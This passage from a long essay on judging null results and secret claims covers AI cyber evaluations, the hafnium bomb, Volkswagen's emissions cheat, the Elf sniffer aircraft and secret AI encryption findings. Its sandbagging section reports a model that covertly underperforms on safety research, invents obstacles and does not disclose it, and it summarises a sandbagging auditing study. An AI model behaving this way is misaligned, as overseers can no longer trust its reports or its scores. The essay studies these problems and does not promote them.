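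The calculation assumes that the tasks are equally difficult and independent, which is doubtful here. If some are much easier than others, the 7 per cent bound applies only to the average success rate, and the model could do far better on the easy ones. Because all 41 flaws are in the same piece of software, a single missing skill might explain most of the failures. If the 41 tasks provide as much evidence as ten independent ones, the bound rises to about 26 per cent.

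The zero is still informative, because other models succeeded on about half of the same tasks. Evaluators would have learned nothing about Kimi K3 from a zero on a test that no model could pass. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress through 16 stages. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, or about five stages per task, compared with 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76 per cent for the leading American models.

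The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack that AISI had already used on Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge (TechInformed, 2026), so step 17 is probably less than halfway through the work. But Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of 10 attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent, but it shows that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network. Failures alone, however many, could not have proved that the model lacked this capability.

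The two institutes called their assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements had limited which tests they could run, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. The security company Irregular later tested a copy it hosted itself. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model the company had seen solve a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. The model solved nothing in a harder suite that required original research on real software.

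Kimi K3 may be weak at writing exploits, despite being a strong general model, because its training data contained little advanced hacking. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's filters would have kept most such material out of those outputs. This is a guess that relies on an accusation, but it affects how far the bound applies. If Kimi K3 saw too few examples of hacking, anyone who has the weights could train it on more and build a better hacking model. The 7 per cent figure describes only the model as the evaluators ran it in July.

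### The hafnium bomb

Physicists can often set much tighter bounds than this. They did so twice for hafnium, and the Pentagon continued to fund research.

Hafnium-178m2 is a *nuclear isomer*, a nucleus stuck in an excited state. Its spin differs so much from that of the states below it that it decays slowly, with a half-life of 31 years. Each decay releases 2.45 million electronvolts as gamma rays. Science & Technology Review (2005), the Livermore laboratory's magazine, cited estimates that one gram could release more energy than 200 kilograms of TNT. If someone could trigger that release on demand, the isomer might make an explosive more powerful than chemical weapons but less powerful than nuclear ones.

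In January 1999 Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, reported that X-rays could trigger a hafnium isomer to release its energy. His group had pointed a dental X-ray machine at less than a microgram of the isomer and counted a few per cent more gamma rays at two energies. According to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004), the excess was under three standard deviations, and it implied that the nuclei absorbed X-rays about a million times more readily than theory allowed. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who was about to become chief scientist of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was unimpressed. He recalls in *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb* that almost as many gamma-ray lines had weakened under the X-rays as had strengthened, roughly as expected from noise.

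Zimmerman asked JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, to review the evidence. Its panel, led by the Caltech theorist Steven Koonin, called the result "a priori implausible" and the experiment "inconclusive, at best". It also concluded that a bomb would fizzle even if the trigger worked. It still recommended a definitive experiment at a synchrotron, a machine that produces extremely bright X-rays.

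Physicists from the Livermore, Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories tested Collins's claim at Argonne, using X-rays about 100,000 times as intense as his, at energies from 10 to 100 keV (thousand electronvolts). The increase in the decay rate should be proportional to the X-ray intensity, so the increase of a few per cent reported with the dental X-ray machine should have become a few thousandfold. In 2001 the team reported no increase.

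Collins replied that the trigger needed X-rays below 20 keV, and that aluminium in the Argonne target had absorbed them. The objection was reasonable because Collins's group had reported evidence for the lower energy before the Argonne experiment began. In 2002 the Argonne team repeated the experiment with thin layers of hafnium on beryllium, which lets weak X-rays through, and again found no effect, this time searching down to 4 keV. Argonne National Laboratory put the upper limits on any effect at between a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the published claims.

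This time Collins objected that the new target contained too little of the isomer. That objection was much weaker, because X-rays that speed up the decay would raise the rate by the same percentage in a small sample as in a large one. A smaller sample makes the count noisier, but a statistical limit already accounts for that noise.

Collins had meanwhile moved to a Japanese synchrotron and reported a new four-standard-deviation excess just above 9.56 keV, the energy needed to knock out one of hafnium's inner electrons. About one such ionisation in 600 reportedly triggered a nucleus. A Russian theorist, Evgenii Tkalya, calculated that the proposed mechanism was many orders of magnitude too weak. James Carroll, who had left Collins's group, ran several experiments with new partners and got only null results.

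Even if the new figures were right, the isomer could not be a power source. Triggering one nucleus would take six hundred ionisations at 9.56 keV, or about 5.7 MeV of X-rays, and the nucleus would release only 2.45 MeV. William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist, allowed for an imperfect target and estimated the energy needed at 16 MeV.

The Pentagon remained enthusiastic despite all this. In September 2002 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that the Defense Department funds, concluded that the 1999 paper "should not have passed peer review". A few months later DARPA set up a panel on how to manufacture the isomer in quantity. Collins spoke at its first meeting. Herrmannsfeldt, a panel member, begged the chairman to invite someone from the Argonne team too, but the chairman thought that would be "too disruptive". In August 2003 Herrmannsfeldt and four other members wrote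 to ask for an independent review of the triggering evidence before any more work on applications. They had still not got one by May 2004.

Fear of a missed capability was part of the reason. Zimmerman remembers a Defense Intelligence Agency briefing that linked a large, unexplained Russian site to isomers, apparently because the Russians had shown "interest" in the subject. The briefing also included an estimate that a five-pound hafnium grenade could explode with the force of two kilotons of TNT. Five pounds of the pure isomer contain only about 0.7 kilotons of energy, so officials could have rejected that claim with simple arithmetic, without an experiment.

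DARPA had budgeted $30 million for 2004 and 2005 but cut this roughly in half in the spring of 2004. AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* (2004) records that both congressional armed services committees then rejected the $4 million requested for 2005. The House committee cited the failure of "distinguished scientists" to replicate the triggering, and was especially doubtful about studying production before anyone had shown that the trigger worked. The Senate committee thought the subject deserved a smaller programme of basic research.

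The Air Force still paid for isomer research by Carroll, the former collaborator, in 2005 and 2006, according to Carroll's *Foundations of Isomer Physics for Energy Applications* (2008). This was closer to what the Senate had wanted. More questionably, according to Zimmerman, the Department of Energy supported another triggering experiment, TRIP. Zimmerman suggested taking readings with the target removed and with ordinary hafnium in its place, and keeping the experimenters from tuning their instruments to favour the isomer. The organisers rejected these suggestions. Supporters called TRIP a success, but DARPA restricted the final report to official use. A Livermore review in 2008 found that no independent group had confirmed any of the positive results. Zimmerman was a committed opponent and his account reflects that, but the Argonne limits do not depend on it.

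### When a claim can no longer fail

Collins was entitled to object to a test. An assessor who refuses to hear objections will sometimes miss a real effect, but it is hard to know when to stop hearing them.

If a test misses a real effect only 5 per cent of the time and never finds one that isn't there, a null result divides the odds that the claim is true by 20. Suppose the claimant then objects that the test could not have detected the effect, and the objection has a 40 per cent chance of being right. The chance of missing a real effect rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.43, so the same result only about halves the odds. A retest that removes the objection makes a null result strong evidence again. But if the claimant can always find another objection, a null result becomes almost as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, and the claim is no longer testable.

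Collins's first reply was useful because he told the critics which X-rays to try. The complaint about sample size would have been more useful with a figure for how much isomer was enough. A revised claim also has to fit the original data, and the claim that only X-rays below 20 keV worked fitted badly. The dental machine's output peaked at about 30 keV, so most of the beam would have done nothing, and the rest would have needed an even larger effect than the one theorists had already objected to as a million times too large.

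As with the bomb detectors, a government can prevent most of this by getting the claimant to agree in advance to the test conditions and to a result that would end the funding. The TRIP organisers invited critics to comment on the plan on condition that they would accept a finding of triggering if the organisers had followed their suggestions. Zimmerman mentions no matching promise from the supporters to accept a failure.

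### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The hafnium nuclei could not tell whose laboratory they were in. Volkswagen's diesel cars more or less could.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. It expected low emissions that it could cite as an example for Europe. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and both passed the official test at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory, where a car follows a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers. On the road, portable instruments showed the Volkswagen Jetta emitting 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so instrument error was an unlikely explanation.

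Volkswagen's software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the official emissions test, it ran the pollution controls fully. Otherwise it cut them back. Regulators' tests had found no violation for years, and a thousand more on laboratory rollers would have reduced the statistical uncertainty in that result without revealing anything about emissions on the road.

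The engineers published their findings in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and that December it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. (It later admitted that its updates had also made the software better at recognising a test.) In May 2015 California's engineers tested updated cars and found that they still polluted far too much on the road. They also changed the laboratory test to repeat one part many times, and emissions rose during the run.

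Volkswagen's explanations for the discrepancy kept failing, but it could probably have kept producing new ones. The regulators then refused to approve its 2016 diesels for sale until it accounted for the discrepancy. In August 2015 an employee, defying instructions, told California officials that the cars behaved differently on the rollers, and the company formally admitted this on 3 September. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software responsible. Road measurements had exposed the discrepancy, but the regulators needed the power to withhold approval to learn its cause.

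### Elicitation and sandbagging

An AI model can score low without any deception like Volkswagen's. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget and repeated attempts. If evaluators do this poorly, a null result may reflect their effort more than the model's ability.

In one series of cyber tests, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare results over several years. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that under this limit OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was fully reliable on five of the six longest tasks but not on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt. The limit makes sense for measuring a trend, but anyone who used the limited test to find out whether GPT-5.5 could do that task would have got the wrong answer.

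Refusals cause a similar problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes declined AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the evaluators tested the American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off. Still, AISI acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not tune anything specifically for them.

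*Sandbagging* means performing below one's real ability in a test, either because the developer designed it that way, as with Volkswagen's software, or because of the model's own behaviour. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* described something close to the second kind. Staff had noticed the GPT-6 Astra model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks under two descriptions. It completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was described as research on making models more capable. Astra did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

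The underperformance was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved activities such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of them. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

This is evidence that the apparent purpose of a task can change a model's score by more than a third, and evaluators' tasks often look like safety research. It is not direct evidence that Astra hides dangerous abilities from government evaluators, whose tests are different. Comparing matched tasks is a good way to look for an effect of apparent purpose, because it doesn't depend on the model reporting that it underperformed deliberately, but it requires many tasks. At these success rates, an evaluator would want roughly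 250 independent items under each description for a gap of six percentage points to be two standard errors from zero.

Deliberate sandbagging is harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team secretly train some of five models to underperform and asked a team of auditors to identify them. The auditors could not do so reliably. Prompting did not consistently recover the hidden ability, but further training did, even with a single correct example. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters little to an evaluator who mainly wants to know what a model could be made to do, because the higher score is the better estimate either way. The larger obstacle is access, since an evaluator can train a closed model only if its developer allows it.

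### How quickly a null result goes out of date

A null result about an AI model can become outdated within weeks, whereas one about hafnium should hold indefinitely because the physics does not change. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed the AI Security Institute's industrial range, Cooling Tower. In May, the institute reported that a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in training) had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The same checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 previously.

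Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) adds that the stronger version was the one Anthropic had given to its partners on 7 April, the day it announced the model. AISI's published failure therefore described a weaker version than the one companies were already using when the result was published.

Luck could account for some of the change. Epoch AI lists every other model at 0 out of 10 on Cooling Tower. If the two versions were equally able, and three successes fell at random among their twenty attempts, all three would land in the later version's ten about 11 per cent of the time. But the improvement was probably real, because Epoch AI also found the later version much stronger on other tests of exploit development.

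Results on CyScenarioBench, the suite on which Irregular tested Kimi K3, changed almost as fast. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero. A few months later closed models were solving tasks, and by the summer the open-weight model Kimi K3 had solved one too. An evaluator who publishes a null result should at least identify the exact version tested and set a date for testing again. If the model has open weights, someone may also need to repeat the test on modified versions that other people make.

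### Developers who say a capability is absent

AI developers also publish null results. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, examined the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The models often scored well on tests of dangerous knowledge or skills, but the companies concluded that the models were not dangerously capable, usually without explaining why the scores supported that conclusion. Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies' tests drew out too little of what the models could do, and that the companies disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered.

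The criticism was fair. A test cannot support a claim that a capability is absent unless some result would have changed the company's mind. Collins's critics could never satisfy him for the same reason.

Some developers have since avoided the problem by claiming less in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for a model that could, which was a sensible response to an inconclusive test. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that most of its automated tests of AI research ability could no longer rule out the next danger level because the model had done so well on them. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead, none of whom thought the model could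 replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The employees were colleagues using the same model, so their answers were not independent, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. This evidence is thin, but the card discloses enough for readers to judge it themselves.

Test scores in developers' reports can still be hard to interpret. Google reported a score of zero on CyScenarioBench for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. No publicly evaluated model had solved any task in the suite by then, so readers could not tell whether the model was weak or the test was beyond every model of the time. Epoch AI lists later scores of 29 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37 per cent for Mythos 5, which show that the tasks are solvable. Meta's Muse Spark also scored zero, but that result is more informative because other models were solving tasks by the time Meta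 released it in April 2026.

No developer appears to have publicly denied a capability that AISI or CAISI reported. In the known disagreements, DeepSeek and Z.ai rated their models more highly than CAISI did. The lack of public denials is also a null result, and a weak one, because a developer may settle a dispute with an evaluator in private, CAISI's successor has stopped publishing its findings on models, and a classified review would hide any dispute completely. Developers have also had little reason to dispute a high hacking score as long as it did not delay a release.

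## Judging a claim whose evidence is secret

Some people keep evidence secret to protect a real capability, because a rival who saw the evidence could copy the method or prepare a defence. Others do it to stop anyone from checking a claim that would fail. In both cases, outsiders see a confident statement and a refusal to explain it.

Two cases involving the NSA show that an agency can have a good reason for secrecy in one case and still not deserve trust in the next. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard with the agency's advice, and neither would explain how IBM had chosen certain tables of numbers inside it. Critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 the academic cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack on such ciphers and found that these tables resisted it unusually well. IBM later confirmed that its designers had known about the attack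 and kept quiet so that others would not learn it. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, which also contained unexplained numbers. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose those numbers could have kept a key for predicting the output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had done so, and NIST withdrew the generator.

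A claimant's secrecy is very weak evidence for or against the claim. If 90 per cent of claimants with a real capability refuse to show their evidence, and 95 per cent of those without one also refuse, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95 and barely changes the odds that the claim is true. The claimant's response to a test that would keep the secret safe is more useful evidence. If 80 per cent of claimants with a real capability would accept such a test and only 30 per cent of the others would, refusing the test has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.7, which cuts the odds that the claim is true by more than two-thirds.

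### The oil-sniffing aircraft

In 1976 the French state oil company Elf signed a contract with Aldo Bonassoli, an Italian inventor, and Alain de Villegas, a Belgian count. The two men said their machine could detect oil deposits from an aircraft and display pictures of them on a screen. Antoine Pinay, a former prime minister, vouched for them. Elf paid them roughly a billion francs over the next three years.

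Secrecy seemed reasonable. An oil company that could detect what lay underground would want to buy drilling rights before its competitors found out. Officials also thought that a machine able to do this through rock might locate submerged submarines, which would have threatened France's own nuclear deterrent. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing knew of the project and approved of keeping it secret. The inventors would not let Elf's engineers look inside the machines, and Elf kept most of its scientists away from them.

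The early flights seemed successful because the machine identified oil fields that Elf already knew about, but anyone who had seen a map of those fields could have done the same. Elf found no oil when it drilled at new sites the machine had picked, and the inventors said the equipment needed adjusting.

In 1979 André Giraud, the industry minister, asked the nuclear physicist Jules Horowitz to examine the machine. Bonassoli offered to show that it could produce an image of a ruler on the other side of a wall. Horowitz bent the ruler where Bonassoli could not see it, but the screen showed a straight ruler. The inventors had evidently prepared the picture beforehand.

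Horowitz could test the machine without opening it or knowing how it worked. He needed only to know one fact about the target that Bonassoli didn't. Elf could have run the same test with only a ruler before it signed the contract, and the inventors could not have objected that it would expose their method.

The secrecy also outlasted any military reason for it, and by the end it protected only reputations. Elf ended the arrangement in 1979, but the state auditors' report on the affair stayed confidential. The public learned what had happened only in December 1983, when the newspaper *Le Canard enchaîné* published the story.

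### Dennis Montgomery's decoding software

In 2003 Dennis Montgomery, a software developer in Nevada, persuaded the CIA that Al-Qaeda was hiding messages in Al Jazeera's television broadcasts. He said his software could extract bar codes from the picture containing flight numbers and map coordinates. The CIA took the results to the White House. That December the government raised the national threat level, and Air France cancelled six flights between Paris and Los Angeles at the request of the United States.

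By the earlier threshold, *F* / (*F* + *M*), even a 1 per cent chance that the messages were real might have justified cancelling the flights, because stranding a few hundred passengers is a small harm compared with a hijacked airliner. But the CIA had already been receiving Montgomery's results for some time. A cheap test of the software would have improved every later decision, and nobody seems to have required one.

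French officials were annoyed about the flights and wanted to know where the warning had come from. They had a French technology company study the broadcasts, and it concluded that the picture did not contain enough pixels to hold the bar codes. The company did not need Montgomery's code for this either, because any hidden message had to fit into the broadcast, and anyone could record Al Jazeera. The CIA stopped using the software early in 2004.

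A test like Horowitz's would have worked here too. The CIA could have given Montgomery twenty unlabelled recordings, ten of Al Jazeera broadcasts and ten of the same broadcasts with every frame slightly blurred to destroy any fine pattern. Software that really read bar codes would have found them only in the unblurred recordings, and software that made up its results could have matched that only by chance.

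The CIA did not warn other buyers effectively, and Montgomery and his companies kept winning military contracts, including one from the Air Force in 2009. When he and a former business partner fought over the software in court, the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a trial. Invoking the privilege also kept the public from learning how the CIA had been deceived. Montgomery has maintained that the software was real, and prosecutors never charged him over it.

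### The case for closed review and the case for open scrutiny

In both cases, secrecy kept the claims even from experts with security clearance. France had many physicists whom it trusted with nuclear secrets, and the CIA employed people who understood digital video.

Closed review by cleared experts has advantages. They can see all the evidence, whereas an open panel can see only what the government will release. GAO's staff, for example, could examine the X-ray laser's disputed measurements, even though GAO could not explain its conclusion in public. Companies will also show reviewers trade secrets that they would never publish. A government can release a secret finding later, but it cannot take back a published method for defeating a lock that millions of people still use. Even learning that something is possible can help a rival decide which line of research to fund.

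The main argument for open scrutiny is that nobody knows in advance who will find the mistake. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, posted a paper on a quantum algorithm that would have undermined some of the new encryption standards. Eight days later two researchers, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick, had independently found an error in one step, and Chen agreed that it was fatal. A closed panel might also have found the error, but it might have taken months, while officials planned as if the paper were right.

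Open scrutiny also finds weaknesses in systems that experts trust. SIKE, a candidate for one of NIST's encryption standards, survived years of public study. In 2022 the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The attack used a theorem from 1997 that few cryptographers knew. An official choosing a panel of cryptographers to assess SIKE would have had little reason to include a specialist in that theorem.

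Open scrutiny is the better default when publishing a true claim would do little harm, as with most physics. When publication could be dangerous, a government can start with closed review and set a date for reconsidering the secrecy. Either way, the assessor should treat whether the method works as a separate question from how it works. Elf had a plausible reason to keep its machine's workings secret, but no good reason to avoid checking whether the machine worked.

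### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA has tried to build a closed review that a claimant cannot easily steer. Several companies say they will build a quantum computer big enough to be useful, and most guard their designs closely. The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which DARPA began in 2024, asks whether any of them can build a machine by 2033 whose results are worth more than it costs to run. It has three stages:

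1. In Stage A, which lasts six months, a company describes the machine it wants to build and why it should be possible.
2. In Stage B, which lasts a year, reviewers examine the company's research plan, including what could go wrong and how the company would deal with it.
3. In Stage C, reviewers test the hardware.

A company can receive up to about $1 million for the first stage, $15 million for the second and $300 million for the third. The reviewers come from government laboratories, universities and non-profit research centres, and they see confidential designs and data. DARPA announces which companies advance but does not publish its analysis.

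The stages are a sensible way to set how much evidence DARPA requires. A false acceptance in Stage A wastes a million dollars, so DARPA can afford to let in ideas that probably won't work, but it needs much better evidence before Stage C. An early pass is therefore only weak evidence that DARPA believes the machine will be built, though a company can still mention it to investors.

The case of Microsoft's topological qubits shows what a confidential review can and cannot do for outsiders. A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer, and most kinds lose their information easily. A topological qubit would store information in Majorana modes, states shared between the two ends of a very thin wire, so a disturbance at one end would be less likely to corrupt it. In early February 2025, DARPA moved Microsoft and another company, PsiQuantum, into the last phase of a predecessor programme. That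 phase had the same technical goals as Stage C. Two weeks later, Microsoft announced Majorana 1, which it called the first processor to run on topological qubits.

Many physicists doubted it. *Nature* published a paper by Microsoft's team the same day, but its editors noted in the review file that the results were not evidence of Majorana modes in the devices. Imperfections in a wire can produce ordinary states that look very similar to Majorana modes. Microsoft used a test it called the topological gap protocol to tell them apart, and put the chance that a device passing the test was not topological at under 8 per cent. Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, argued that whether a device passed could depend on which range of data the researchers looked at. Microsoft rejected the criticism and said it had newer measurements that were not in the paper.

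In 2021, a Microsoft-backed group at Delft had to retract its 2018 *Nature* paper on Majorana modes after two outside physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, obtained more of the raw data and found that the paper had left out results that didn't fit its claim.

DARPA's decision to advance Microsoft does not show whether its reviewers saw data that answered Legg, or had the same doubts and thought the company's plan was worth more testing anyway. DARPA was also asking whether Microsoft could plausibly build a useful machine by 2033, while Legg was asking whether the existing devices contained the effect. The first question depends on the second, so the reviewers must have thought the effect had a reasonable chance of being real, but outsiders cannot tell whether that meant 20 per cent or 90. DARPA could help by publishing which objections its reviewers considered, even without their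 answers.

In November 2025, DARPA announced that 11 companies had reached Stage B. That stage is meant to last a year, so their first Stage C decisions were due around the end of 2026.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

AI developers have now brought the NSA a claim that is much harder for outsiders to judge, because even its subject is secret. VandeHei reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began privately telling the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption.

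On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on a different result. Unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics of lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which underlies two standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an independent group of cryptographers found the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic had shown the group and the government its results before publication. Open scrutiny followed this closed review, and within days outsiders had a fairly clear idea of how much the result mattered.

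On 2 December the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its press release, reprinted by Design & Reuse as *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, called recent discoveries by AI companies, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). None of the three named a company or an algorithm.

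Eight technology companies backed the NSA's advice. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, one of the eight, had received a private briefing and was much more alarming. *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) takes its title from what he wrote. He suggested that administrators assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which together protect most web traffic. He soon retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*).

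The official statements sound contradictory, but they need not be. Let *x* be the number of years some information must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break it. The mathematician Michele Mosca pointed out that the information is in danger if

*x* + *y* > *z*

An adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them later. If a diplomatic cable must stay secret for 20 years, the embassy needs five years to replace its equipment, and a practical attack is ten years away, the embassy is already late. A login code that expires in a minute is safe as long as the bank replaces its encryption within those ten years. So the NSA could tell organizations with long-lived secrets to hurry while all three agencies told everyone else not to panic. The phrase "immediate and widespread" also leaves open the possibility of a threat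 that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but some years away.

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC, Britain's cyber defence authority, confirmed that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse would not say which algorithms it affected or whether it needed a quantum computer, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, issued a short statement that evening that also named no algorithm (NIST, 2026). Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks NIST was referring only to the lattice work when it expressed confidence in the new standards.

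On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, but they planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 rather than several years later.

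The next day VandeHei reported in Axios that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A Reuters story also published on 6 December, and reprinted in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two anonymous sources who said that all three companies had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The sources also said that the NSA was considering rules under which people doing such work would need security clearances and the agency would see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such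 research is done and who sees the results.

### What outsiders can and cannot conclude

The announcements very probably have something real behind them. An attack on encryption is mathematics, so a specialist with access can check it step by step, which no one at Elf could do with the sniffer machine. Two rival companies say they found weaknesses separately. They also believe their findings enough to rush an expensive upgrade and, if Reuters is right, give up a line of research.

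But the confirmations are less independent than they look. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not explain how the NCSC concluded that the discovery was valid. The eight companies that backed the NSA did so after briefings. Nobody has said whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness, which would be better confirmation than two different ones. The people involved also have interests, since AI developers benefit from a reputation for powerful models and the NSA would gain a first look at other people's discoveries. These interests could explain some exaggeration, but they don't easily explain why so many competitors would support an invented finding.

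Outsiders know much less about what the finding is. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, compared the algorithms in the NSA's guidance and inferred that common elliptic curves with 256-bit keys were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). The inference is intelligent, but the guidance is weak evidence for it. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not describe the listed algorithms as broken and had not approved any of them for national security systems. For years, the NSA had already preferred the larger versions that it suggested as a stopgap. It might therefore have written much the same list without a discovery.

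Soghoian also records that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was broken. This supports Valsorda if the source had seen the finding, but adds little if the source had only read analyses like Valsorda's. Prince's advice pointed to RSA as well. He may have known more, or may just have been telling administrators to be careful.

Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They often call a system broken if an attack on it takes less work than its designers promised, even if nobody could carry out that attack. The table shows how long an attack would take on an imaginary computer that performs a billion billion (10¹⁸) steps a second.

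| Steps the attack needs | Time |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ (roughly what a 256-bit curve should require) | about 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | about 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | two weeks |

A cryptographer could call the curve broken in either of the last two rows. The attack in the second row is more than 200 million times faster than the designers meant any attack to be, but it is still useless. A government with the computer in the third row could read some of the world's most important secrets, though it could attack only one key at a time. As with the earlier distinction between an effect and a performance claim, almost all the practical consequences depend on the performance.

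The reports do not settle how serious the threat is. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the joint statement as suggesting that AI is not close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography. VandeHei's "plausibly could", given enough computing power, sounds much worse, but how bad it is depends on how much computing power is needed. The threat is close if the companies mean a few months of a large data centre, but not if they mean a thousand times all the computers on Earth. Both descriptions are compatible with "no immediate threat". Reuters's report of a pause does not help much either, because the NSA would want to control a promising line of research well before it produced a usable attack.

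An organisation can still act sensibly without the details. The advice to adopt post-quantum cryptography was sound before the discovery, because of the threat from quantum computers, and it is the same whichever older algorithm turns out to be weak. But the missing details do affect the order and speed of the work. A company with ten thousand systems needs to know which to fix first, and Soghoian worries that a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline. Investors had even less information. Bitcoin fell sharply while shares in security companies rose, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

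The government has a good argument for withholding the method, but a weaker one for saying nothing about the size of the problem. Stating a minimum cost for the best known attack would have told defenders a great deal without revealing how it works. Soghoian would go further, letting briefed cryptographers discuss their briefings and having NIST, not the NSA, speak for the government. This would calm people if the finding is modest, but if it is serious, even a careful expert could reveal too much by answering questions. The case for his proposal therefore depends on how serious the finding is, which only insiders know.

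### Proving an ability without revealing the method

People can prove that they can do something without explaining how. In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia, who had a secret method for solving cubic equations, met a rival in a public contest in which each set the other 30 problems. Tartaglia solved all of his rival's problems. Anyone could check his answers by substituting them into the equations, but the answers didn't reveal his method.

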